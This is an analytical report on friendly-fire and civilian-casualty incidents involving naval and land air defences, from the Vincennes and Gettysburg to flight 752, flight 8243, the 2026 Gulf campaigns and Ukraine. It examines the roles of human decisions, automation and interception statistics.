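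An order to hold fire would have had to come within seconds to prevent the second launch. An order after the launch might still have protected the second jet, because "hold fire" in American air defence is an emergency order that also covers missiles in flight, if the system can stop them. The later minutes mattered most for the third jet and any other aircraft still waiting to land. Investigators nevertheless found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the *Gettysburg* from firing on the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

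### Why the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators judged Hodges's decision to engage by all the information available to him, including information he had not taken in. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with few good options. But they found that he could have understood and reduced the risks from his faulty equipment and poorly prepared watch team, and so concluded that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

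Fogarty had applied a more lenient test to Rogers in 1988. He asked whether the decision was prudent given the information the captain had *and used*, and concluded that it was. The captain of the *Gettysburg* might also have been cleared under that test, since he too acted on a false picture from his own team. Rogers would have had more trouble under the stricter test of 2025, because the correct altitude was on a console beside him. The same kind of mistake can therefore count as reasonable or unreasonable, depending on whether the captain must answer for what his crew failed to tell him. This matters for any claim that a human decision makes a weapon accountable.

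Speed might have offered another clue. A Super Hornet about to land on a carrier flies at roughly 70 metres per second, while a subsonic cruise missile typically flies at more than 250. If the first jet had already slowed for landing, its speed should have raised doubts that it was a missile, although it could still have resembled a drone.

Responsibility extended beyond the cruiser to Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the American fleet in the region at the time. He wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its limited proficiency. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times described his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not establish whether the Navy removed him for cause.

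### What the $55 million was for

Navy officials said in December 2025 that they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in Aegis. Most of the money went on software that more than 30 warships had been using in combat. The officials singled out a fault in how Aegis exchanged data with IFF, which they had found on other ships as well as the *Gettysburg*. They said they were "on a path" to clear the backlog, which suggests that the work was not complete. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives for surface crews, because better IFF software could not correct human errors such as an officer's failure to repeat an unheeded warning.

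Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the software faults in more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the report came out. He said Aegis held up three kinds of message that could have identified the jet: encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of the jet's own radar signals. In his account, one operator did receive a valid IFF reply, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and somebody labelled the jet a missile when it reappeared. Another operator recognised the jet's radar but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, so the report got stuck in the computer.

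Eyer relied on unnamed sources. The official findings about IFF and Link 16 support part of his account, but the stories of the two operators are less certain. If they are true, the crew of the *Gettysburg* had enough correct information to save the jet, but it did not get from one console to another. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed is hard to reconcile with either version, or with its own description of the IFF and radar faults. It may mean only that the missile and launcher worked as designed.

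### Phalanx accidents

The Phalanx gun classifies objects by their movement, without IFF, so it can hit friendly forces even when it works perfectly. On the *Vincennes*, one of the two Phalanx guns was broken and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could search for missiles but not shoot. Crews on other ships have had less protection against friendly fire.

In October 1989, during an exercise off the American east coast, the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. The falling drone was still moving like a threat, and the gun could not detect that a friendly ship lay behind the drone.

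The best-known wartime case occurred on 25 February 1991, when Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. A Pentagon report on depleted uranium ammunition, published in 2000, gives the usual account. The *Missouri* launched chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic target-acquisition mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away, without injuring anyone. A British destroyer, HMS *Gloucester*, shot down the Silkworm that threatened the ships.

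The record does not make clear whether the gun fired without human approval, although writers often cite this incident as a case of a machine firing by itself. "Automatic target acquisition" describes how the gun finds a target, and does not establish whether anyone approved the burst. It is also unclear how drifting chaff could have met criteria meant for fast, approaching objects, unless the gun had picked up a chaff round still in flight. The incident does show that one ship's defence can create a false target for another's.

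On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the A-6 instead of the target it was towing. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's engagement area. The officer authorised the gun to fire, but his order allowed it to attack anything it found in that area, including the A-6.

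### The German frigate and the unclaimed drone

In late February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen*, protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea as part of a European Union mission, detected a drone that it could not identify. German media reported that the drone sent no IFF reply and that the crew asked allied forces in the area whether it was theirs. When nobody claimed it, the frigate fired two SM-2 missiles, but both failed and fell into the sea.

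The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, apparently on a separate operation that the Americans had not coordinated with the European mission. Germany's defence ministry acknowledged that its frigate had fired at a drone that later proved not to be hostile. No investigation has been published, so the details are much less certain than those of the *Vincennes* or *Gettysburg* incidents. The frigate did not hit the drone only because its missiles failed. The crew had looked for evidence beyond their own screens, as critics of the Patriot crews had wanted, but the answer they received was misleading.

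### Sorting the errors, and whether more time would have helped

Few of these incidents had a single cause, but they differ in where the decisive error entered.

| Ship | Decisive error | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | People misread correct data | An IFF unit that did not follow the selected track |
| *El Paso*, 1989 | The gun obeyed its settings in the wrong situation | A friendly ship in the line of fire |
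| *Jarrett*, 1991 | The gun apparently obeyed its settings in the wrong situation | Chaff from the ship it hit |
| *Yugiri*, 1996 | The gun obeyed its settings in the wrong situation | An officer's order to fire too early |
| *Hessen*, 2024 | Identification data were missing | Poor coordination between allies |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Identification data were wrong or missing | A crew that ignored signs of friendly aircraft |

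More time alone would probably have done little for Flight 655. Rogers learned of the supposed threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, although Crist put his real decision time at under a minute. Reading an altitude takes a few seconds, but the crew had no one free to do it and no habit of checking spoken reports against the console. Waiting was also risky, since an aircraft at 380 knots comes more than six nautical miles closer every minute and Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles. An extra minute would have helped if an officer had used it to pursue the suggestion that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but it would also have given the petty officer time to make more false reports.

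Investigators of the *Gettysburg* incident found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This suggests that the problem was how people used the time they had, rather than a lack of it. A pause after the first launch is more promising than a longer decision window, because by then other people knew of the mistake and the jet's crew could see the missile coming. But a subsonic cruise missile covers about 18 kilometres in a minute, so a compulsory pause after every shot could be disastrous in a real attack. It would make more sense to require one when IFF is known to be faulty and friendly jets are due back, provided the incoming watch has been told about both.

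The *Hessen*'s crew seems to have had time to ask whose drone it was. Waiting longer would have helped only if they had reached someone who knew about the American flight. Shared flight plans would have been more useful, since the crew could have checked them before the drone appeared.

In combat, a Phalanx crew may have only seconds to act, so reviewing each burst is rarely practical. Crews therefore have to prevent accidents like those of the *El Paso* and *Jarrett* beforehand, by blocking fire toward friendly ships and keeping "hold fire" on until a threat justifies removing it. The *Yugiri* accident was an exception because no missile was coming, so the gunnery officer could safely have waited until the towing aircraft was out of the way.

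## Airliners, bystanders and allied jets hit by land and air defences

Land-based air defences often stand close to airports and cities. A mistaken shot can hit an airliner, and even a shot at a real threat can drop wreckage on people below. Official investigators have documented in detail how Iran's Revolutionary Guard mistakenly shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard.

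### Flight 752: a launcher with the wrong bearing

Iran's accident investigators published their final report in March 2021 but treated the military's conduct as outside their scope. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) checks that report against public evidence and classified intelligence. Canada was not neutral, since it lost 55 citizens on the flight and was seeking reparations. Still, its analysts accepted several Iranian claims that would have been easy to dispute, including that nobody ordered the shot.

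At about 2 a.m. that day, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Expecting retaliation, it positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran and put them on the highest alert. Air defence units received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles, although the United States launched none. "Fingers were hovering over buttons to fire," said General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force. The authorities nevertheless kept Tehran's airspace open. They rated the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an enemy as "low", and their only precaution was to require military approval before each departure.

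The launcher was a Russian-made SA-15, also called Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and has a range of 12 to 16 kilometres. It reached its position west of Tehran around midnight. According to Iran, the crew moved it 100 metres at 4.54 a.m., and from then on its direction readings were wrong by 105 degrees.

Such an error rotates the whole radar picture around the launcher. Distances, heights and speeds stay correct, and an approaching aircraft still appears to approach, but from the wrong direction. An aircraft south-east of the launcher, at a compass bearing of 135 degrees, would appear at 240 degrees, roughly south-west. The Canadian analysts concluded that flight 752, climbing out of the airport to the south-east, would probably have looked like something arriving from Iraq.

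They found the misalignment plausible but Iran's explanation of it weak. An SA-15 does not normally need realigning after driving a short distance under its own power, though it can lose its alignment if the crew shuts it down to move it by trailer. Nine flights had left the airport that day before flight 752, four of them after 4.54, and each should have appeared in the wrong place on the launcher's screen. The unit's commanders therefore had several chances to notice that its reports did not match the real traffic.

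Iran's reports give the following sequence, and the Canadian team found no reason to doubt the times:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to a coordination centre, but the message does not arrive |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
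| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The operator therefore took 43 seconds from detection to launch, including 20 seconds after the failed message. Hajizadeh had told the public that the operator had ten seconds to decide. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cross the SA-15's full range in 48 to 64 seconds, so the operator was under real time pressure if he believed what his screen showed.

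Under Iranian procedure, an operator who cannot reach the centre and receives no command to fire is "not authorised to fire", according to an earlier Iranian report quoted by OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and aircraft operators. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, but it could not confirm that he ever tried to call. Iranian officials suggested that the network might have been overloaded. The team thought this credible and found no evidence of jamming. If the network was overloaded, the safeguard depended on a link that was likely to fail in the conditions where the operator would need it.

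The launcher's crew still had some correct information. The misalignment did not affect the radar's readings of the aircraft's speed and climb, and a Boeing 737 soon after take-off flies at roughly 140 metres per second, little more than half the speed of a typical cruise missile. The SA-15 also has a camera that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although it was dark and the aircraft was low. IFF may have been useless, because Russian military sets can use a different radio band from civil transponders. The military had cleared the flight to start its engines 17 minutes before take-off, but there is no evidence that anyone told the launcher's crew.

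Both governments agree that a person chose to fire, and that he did so twice, 30 seconds apart. The claims about the misalignment and the failed call come largely from Iran's account, and Iran has not released the launcher's recordings. The Canadian team also had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the SA-15, which would make a lack of basic training a poor explanation.

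The case is strong evidence that requiring a human decision does not by itself protect an airliner, but weaker evidence about whether a machine would have done better. A preset rule to fire only at targets faster than 200 metres per second, like the illustrative one for a warship, would have spared flight 752, but it would also let through every drone slower than that. A version loose enough to stop those drones would have relied on the same false bearing as the operator did.

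The Canadian team put most of the blame on the senior officials who placed launchers on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected the airliner whatever the operator believed.

### Flight 8243: official findings and press claims

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack when something damaged it from outside. The crew flew the Embraer 190 across the Caspian Sea to Kazakhstan, where it crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

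Kazakhstan leads the investigation because the aircraft came down there. Orda's *Transport Ministry Releases Preliminary Investigation Report* said that the flight recorders registered two external impacts in the same minute, and that the cabin began losing pressure eight seconds after the first. A year later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (2025) reported that metal fragments, probably steel, had punctured the tubing of one hydraulic system. The investigators thought the fragments might be parts of a warhead but could not identify their origin. They found no traces of explosives and no sign that the oxygen cylinders they tested had blown up, which counts against an explosion on board.

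Russia's account changed. Fortune (2024) reported that three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace and said air defences had been repelling drones over Grozny and two other cities. In October 2025, he blamed a Ukrainian drone and "technical malfunctions" in Russia's air defence system, according to a transcript from the Kremlin (2025). He said two missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the aircraft, possibly by self-destructing.

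The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, pointed out that Pantsir-S1 missiles work by exploding near their target. Carnegie and several news outlets identify the Pantsir, a short-range Russian air defence vehicle, as the weapon used. A proximity fuse, which sets off the warhead when something is close, accounts for both explosions, whereas two missiles would be very unlikely to self-destruct by chance within metres of the same airliner.

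In April 2026, the foreign ministries of Azerbaijan and Russia issued the strongest official statement on responsibility. The *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and announces a settlement that includes compensation. Russia therefore accepts that its air defences caused the crash, but "unintended operation" could describe a launch nobody ordered, which would be a failure of automation; a missile that switched from a drone to the airliner; or a crew that fired at the wrong track, which would be a human error like the one near Tehran.

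In July 2025 the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published audio and an anonymous letter that gave a different account (MCAC, *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243*, 2025). The letter supposedly contained a signed statement by a Russian air defence officer, who said he had authorised the strike on orders from the defence ministry while his communications equipment was faulty. This material cannot settle who or what fired, because nobody has publicly authenticated it and a strike on orders would contradict the two governments' later statement.

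Russian evidence may never become public. Azerbaijan's foreign minister said that Russia's chief investigator had written to say the criminal case had ended, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Kazakhstan's investigation continued after the settlement, the news site Caucasian Knot reported, and the transport ministry promised to publish a final report. A deputy prime minister said it would describe step by step when the aircraft was hit and why it crashed, according to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*. Investigators can answer those questions from wreckage much more easily than they can determine which mode an air defence battery was in.

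The degree of automation is therefore unknown, and citing flight 8243 as an example of a machine firing by itself, or of a crew misusing one, is guesswork. The airliner did fly into an active drone defence, and one of Kazakhstan's working groups is examining how the Russian and Azerbaijani authorities and the airline assessed that risk beforehand.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six airmen ejected and survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

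Most readers would take "air defenses" to mean ground batteries, and early commentary in the magazine New Lines discussed Kuwait's Patriots and treated the incident as a warning about AI systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that by the next day, people familiar with the case said ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Wall Street Journal then quoted an American official who said that one F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. A second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

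Physical evidence fits that account but does not prove it. The War Zone said the damage to one jet was consistent with a missile fired by another aircraft, and a former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage in which the Kuwaiti pilot seems to have been close enough to recognise his target by eye.

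The same former pilot found the episode "perplexing". An allied pilot should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, go and look at it. Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

In June, three men presented as pilots on Iranian state television said that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet, and that the confusion had led a Kuwaiti fighter to attack the F-15Es. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that they placed the raid on the second day of the war. The shootdown took place on the third day by Kuwaiti time, though it was still the evening of 1 March in Washington. An F-15E is also much larger than an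 F-5 and has two tail fins rather than one. The raid may have happened, but the claim that it caused the shootdown is weak.

CENTCOM opened an investigation but has not announced a cause. On 6 December 2026, Toropin (2026) still wrote in the Associated Press article *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the three jets. The account of a single Kuwaiti pilot is therefore likely but unofficial.

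If that account is right, no automatic battery took part, and removing automation from ground batteries would not have saved the F-15Es. A fighter's radar and missiles automate much of the tracking and guidance, but the pilot decides to attack, and this pilot would have done so three times. We cannot tell from the incident whether pilots or batteries make more mistakes, because nobody has published how many correct decisions either made that morning.

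Nine months later, on 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drones and missiles had threatened ships and American forces there, Toropin reports. The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. The Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which describes the error more precisely.

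### Why a correct decision can kill people below

An interceptor breaks up a threat, but the pieces still have to land somewhere. Without air resistance, a fragment released at height *h* with horizontal speed *v* would travel a further

*v*√(2*h*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If a cruise missile is flying at 250 metres per second when an interceptor hits it at a height of 500 metres, pieces could land up to about 2.5 kilometres farther on. For a drone flying at 50 metres per second at 1,000 metres, the figure is about 700 metres. Air resistance shortens these distances and spreads the fragments out. Fuel may still be burning, and the warhead may fall intact. The interceptor comes down as well, whether or not it hit anything.

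Whether a shot saves lives on balance depends on what the threat would have done. Let *H* be the average number of people it would kill if left alone, *q* the chance that the interception succeeds, and *D* the average number killed by wreckage and stray interceptors. Firing saves lives if

*qH* > *D*.

In an invented case where *H* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8 and *D* is 0.02, 200 shots would save 80 people and kill four on the defenders' own side. Each decision to fire would still be correct. If the drone is heading for farmland and *H* is only 0.01, with *q* and *D* unchanged, the same shot would on average kill more people than it saves.

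During the Iranian attacks of 2026, the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates reported on 28 February that debris from intercepted missiles had fallen on a residential area of Abu Dhabi and killed a civilian. The ministry did not publish how the battery was operating, so the degree of automation is unknown. The attribution to debris is reasonably firm, because the government had little reason to invent a death caused by its own defences. The death illustrates the danger of falling debris but does not show that anyone should have held fire, because the missile might have killed many more people if it had got through.

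The cause is more disputed in Bahrain, where an explosion on 9 March injured 32 people in a residential district on the island of Sitra. Bahrain's government eventually acknowledged that a Patriot interceptor was involved and said that it had hit an Iranian drone in mid-air. Independent researchers who studied videos and images concluded that an American-operated Patriot had probably fired the missile, and they found no clear evidence of a drone. An interceptor can cause similar damage in a street whether it hits its target or goes astray, so this case is better evidence that interceptors can injure bystanders than of any particular error. The battery's operating mode is again unknown.

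The clearest recent case in Europe involved a pilot. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, when Russian drones crossed into Poland, something tore the roof off a house in the village of Wyryki. Officials first blamed a drone. The newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* then reported that the guidance of an air-to-air missile from a Polish F-16 had failed and that the missile had hit the house without exploding. A government minister said that everything pointed to a missile fired by a Polish aircraft. The couple inside were unhurt. A person decided to fire, probably correctly, since the drones were real, but the missile failed after launch, when no one could correct it.

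In November 2022 a missile landed in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine and killed two people. Polish and NATO officials concluded that it was probably a stray interceptor from a Ukrainian ground battery, which Ukraine disputed.

Some systems take part of this into account before firing. Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land, which is in effect an estimate of *H*, and Patriot batteries let six Iraqi missiles pass in 2003 after a similar judgement. Estimating *D* is harder, because it depends on where the interception happens and how the target breaks up. The standard formula for assigning weapons to threats leaves *D* out. It could include a penalty for each possible pairing of weapon and threat, so that the computer avoided shots over crowded districts when a later or more distant shot would do. Armed forces may have such a feature, but public descriptions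 of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx controls do not show an operator receiving a debris forecast for an individual shot.

People control this risk mostly before an attack. They can place launchers so that interceptions happen over water or fields, set a minimum interception distance, choose ammunition that destroys itself, and tell residents to stay indoors after the first explosion. Against slow drones, though not ballistic missiles, a crew can also choose when to fire. The crew in the earlier timing example had 348 seconds. A drone covers about 17 kilometres in that time, so the crew can often wait until it is over open ground.

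### False alarms, and shots that did no harm

On 25 March 2018, sirens sounded in southern Israel and Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors, although nobody had fired a rocket. The Israeli military said the system had responded to heavy machine-gun fire from the Gaza Strip, where Hamas was holding an exercise. Bullets fired upwards follow an arc, as rockets do, and the system had apparently calculated that some would land near an Israeli community. Officers attributed the launches to the system's sensitivity settings. At the commonly quoted price of around 50,000 dollars each, the interceptors cost about a million dollars in total.

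The trigger is well established because the military admitted it, but the human role is less clear. A volley so soon after detection suggests that the process was mostly automatic, but the public accounts do not establish whether a soldier approved the launches or merely failed to stop them. The incident shows that a rule based on trajectories can match objects its designers did not have in mind.

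Iron Dome also endangered Israeli aircraft during the fighting with Hamas in May 2021. The military confirmed that the system had shot down one of its own small drones, and Israeli media reported that an interceptor had come close to hitting an Israeli fighter jet. No published investigation explains how the system had labelled the jet or what the crew did. Both incidents happened while large numbers of rockets and many Israeli aircraft shared a small airspace. They show that friendly fire was a real risk, but its size cannot be estimated from two incidents without a count of safe encounters.

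Counter-drone lasers raised aviation safety concerns in Texas when no mass attack was under way. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American civil airspace, announced a ten-day closure of the skies over El Paso, then lifted it within hours. Trump administration officials blamed Mexican cartel drones. News organisations, citing unnamed officials, reported that border agents had been using a laser on loan from the Pentagon before the FAA had resolved its safety concerns, and that at least one target had turned out to be a party balloon.

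About two weeks later, the military used a laser to bring down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, south-east of El Paso. Members of Congress made the mistake public, and the agencies involved acknowledged the engagement, so this episode is much better established than the balloon story. The available accounts of both episodes describe people deciding to use the weapon, but include little about how far software had tracked or classified the target.

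A drone or balloon moves slowly enough to leave minutes for a decision, so lack of time is an unlikely cause. The Fort Hancock crew needed to know that another agency was flying there, just as the crew of the German frigate *Hessen* needed to know about the American Reaper in 2024. A telephone call or a shared flight schedule could have provided that information.

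## What recent mass missile and drone attacks show

Accident reports describe the shots that went wrong, so they can't be used to work out how often a defence succeeds. That requires counts from whole campaigns of how many threats arrived, how many the defenders stopped and how many friendly aircraft they fired on by mistake. Some of these numbers are available for four campaigns: the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, Iran's attacks on Israel since April 2024, Russia's on Ukraine, and Iran's on the Gulf states after the American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Nearly all the numbers come from the armed forces that did the shooting, or from governments that stand to gain from a high or low figure.

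### What the interception rates measure

In the Red Sea, American ships, aircraft and submarines engaged more than 400 Houthi drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles between October 2023 and January 2025, according to *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*, by TWZ (formerly The War Zone). The ships fired 220 missiles and 160 shells. Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, then head of the Navy's surface forces, released those ammunition totals but no interception rate. No Houthi weapon hit an American warship during that period, which is better evidence of the defence's effectiveness than an interception rate would be, because a navy could hardly hide a damaged destroyer. The captain of the *Mason* made his ship's firing decisions himself, but McLane did not say who approved the shots on other ships.

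In April 2024 Iran sent about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel, and about nine ballistic missiles hit, according to *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), by the American think tank FPRI. Israel claimed to have stopped 99 per cent of the attack. On FPRI's numbers, 97 per cent of all the weapons failed to hit, but only about 92 per cent of the ballistic missiles. Slow drones are easier to stop, so including them raises the overall rate. Any missile that broke down in flight also raises it, even though the defenders didn't stop it. In October 2024 Iran fired only ballistic missiles, and more of them than in April. FPRI considers this Iran's most successful attack on Israel up to then. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israeli aircraft suppressed Iran's missile force and so relieved the ground defences, which means a high interception rate in that war would partly reflect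 the bombing.

Interception rates reported in the Gulf depend heavily on wording. The United Arab Emirates reported that Iran launched 137 ballistic missiles at it on 28 February 2026, that its defences destroyed 132 and that five fell in the sea. Binnie (2026) points out in *Iran conflict 2026* that this amounts to claiming a 100 per cent interception rate if the defenders deliberately ignored those five. By 10 March the ministry had detected 262 missiles, of which 19 had fallen in the sea and two on land. That leaves 241 interceptions, or 92 per cent of all the missiles and 99 per cent of those that did not fall in the sea. Binnie puts the rate at 95 per cent. After that date the ministry wrote "engaged" instead of "detected" and stopped separating interceptions from impacts, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate for the later weeks, when interceptors were running short. The country depends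 on foreign business and tourism, which gives it an obvious reason to avoid publishing a low rate.

Other Gulf states' figures vary just as much. Reuters (2026) reported that Qatar's early claims were of intercepting 98 of 101 ballistic missiles but only 24 of 39 drones. CSIS, in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, thought the Gulf states were probably also counting American interceptions as their own. By 30 March the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain together claimed nearly 900 missiles, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, while Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* gives more than 700 ballistic missiles for the whole 38-day American campaign. These totals don't distinguish launches that an operator approved from automatic ones.

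The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports that Russia launched 6,473 Shahed drones in October and that Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 per cent. The rate differed greatly between the older, propeller-driven Shaheds and the new jet-powered ones.

| Threat to Ukraine, 2026 | Approximate number | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
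| Propeller-driven Shaheds, October | 2,400 | 89% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds, October | 4,000 | 66% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds, one week in late November | 1,100 | 77% |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles, September to November | 330 | 8% |

The October numbers for each type combine those rates with the 2,688 jet-powered drones listed as shot down in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). For the November week, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) counts 255 jet-powered drones that got past the defences, which implies about 1,100 launches. The missile figure is the least certain. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions from air force data, but the air force did not disclose how many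 missiles Russia fired. Frontline Data Lab, which works from open sources, estimated 331 launches.

Ukraine has reasons to report both high and low interception rates. High rates against drones reassure its public, and low rates against ballistic missiles support its requests for more Patriot interceptors. The ministry's total for October also includes 4,455 slower drones that Ukraine stopped, of which only about 2,170 can have been Shaheds if the two official counts are compatible. The rest were decoys and Gerberas, which are a cheaper type of drone. A crew that could reliably tell Shaheds from the others would save a great deal of ammunition.

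### Mistaken shots per engagement

Among these campaigns, the Red Sea offers the best basis for an error rate, because it has both a rough count of engagements and an official investigation of a mistake. The *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets, which gives an error rate of 0.5 per cent over about 400 engagements. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 1.8 per cent if the two shots were independent, but they were not, since the same crew fired both within about a minute. Counting them as one error halves the rate.

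The number of engagements is also doubtful. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025), an article on Military.com, reports "380 separate engagements" by ships. But the 220 missiles and 160 shells they fired also add up to 380, so the figure may be a count of rounds. McLane said that the Navy fired about two rounds at each incoming missile. If it did the same for every kind of threat, the ships engaged only about 190 threats, and the error rate doubles to about 1 per cent.

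Both figures are far below the 18 per cent of American Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft in 2003. However, the ships faced hundreds of real threats and the Patriot batteries only nine, so the difference does not show that Aegis crews were 20 or 40 times more careful. The risk per friendly flight would be a fairer comparison, but McLane did not give the number of flights near the ships, which is needed to calculate it.

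The calculation is weaker still for the Iran war. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the US Army's missile defence command, said its forces had shot down more than 1,400 Iranian missiles and drones in the wars of 2025 and 2026 (TWZ, *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*). He attributed 125 ballistic missiles to the first war and over 1,200 threats of all kinds to the second (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Military outcome of the conflict in Hormuz*). The available evidence suggests that other aircraft, not ground batteries, shot down the American jets lost to friendly fire in 2026, three over Kuwait and one near the Strait of Hormuz. If the Army's batteries made no mistakes in 1,200 engagements, their true error rate could still be as high as 0.25 per cent. But Rafferty was counting successful interceptions, so his figures would not include shots at friendly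 aircraft.

Ukraine stops thousands of drones and missiles a month but publishes no comparable count of mistaken hits, so an error rate cannot be calculated. A low rate would not be surprising, because Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in 2022 and its crews have far fewer harmless aircraft to hit than a battery beside a Gulf airport.

Secrecy probably makes all these estimates too low. The public learned that the *Gettysburg* had targeted a third jet only because the loss of the first led to an investigation. If both missiles had missed, the Navy might never have mentioned the episode. Inflated interception counts also lower the estimates, because they include engagements that never happened and count some twice when two countries claim them.

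These rates leave out cases where defenders wrongly held fire. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and that the defenders fired no interceptor. Automatic fire would have helped only if the system could tell the two drones apart, and a rule loose enough to fire on both would also have destroyed the friendly one.

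### How drone defence divides the work

An AI-aimed gun first gets a rough direction from radar or from microphones that pick up the drone's engine. A camera turns that way, software finds the drone in the image and tracks it, and a computer calculates where to aim. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes about a second to travel 800 metres, and in that time a drone flying at 50 metres per second moves 50 metres, many times its own length. People judge that distance badly at night, so software helps a lot with aiming. Deciding to fire is a separate step, which may or may not require an operator's consent.

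With interceptor drones, a radar finds the target and a pilot flies the drone towards it, guided first by the radar and then by video. Close to the target, the pilot may let software lock on and steer the last few hundred metres. In practice, the decision to lock on is the decision to attack. Some makers advertise homing that continues when jamming cuts the video link. This makes the weapon more reliable, but the pilot may then be unable to call off the attack.

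An interceptor's pilot sees the target on video as a normal part of the chase, an advantage the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. The video gives the pilot evidence that is independent of the radar's label. Software that took over the whole pursuit would remove this check unless someone kept watching the video.

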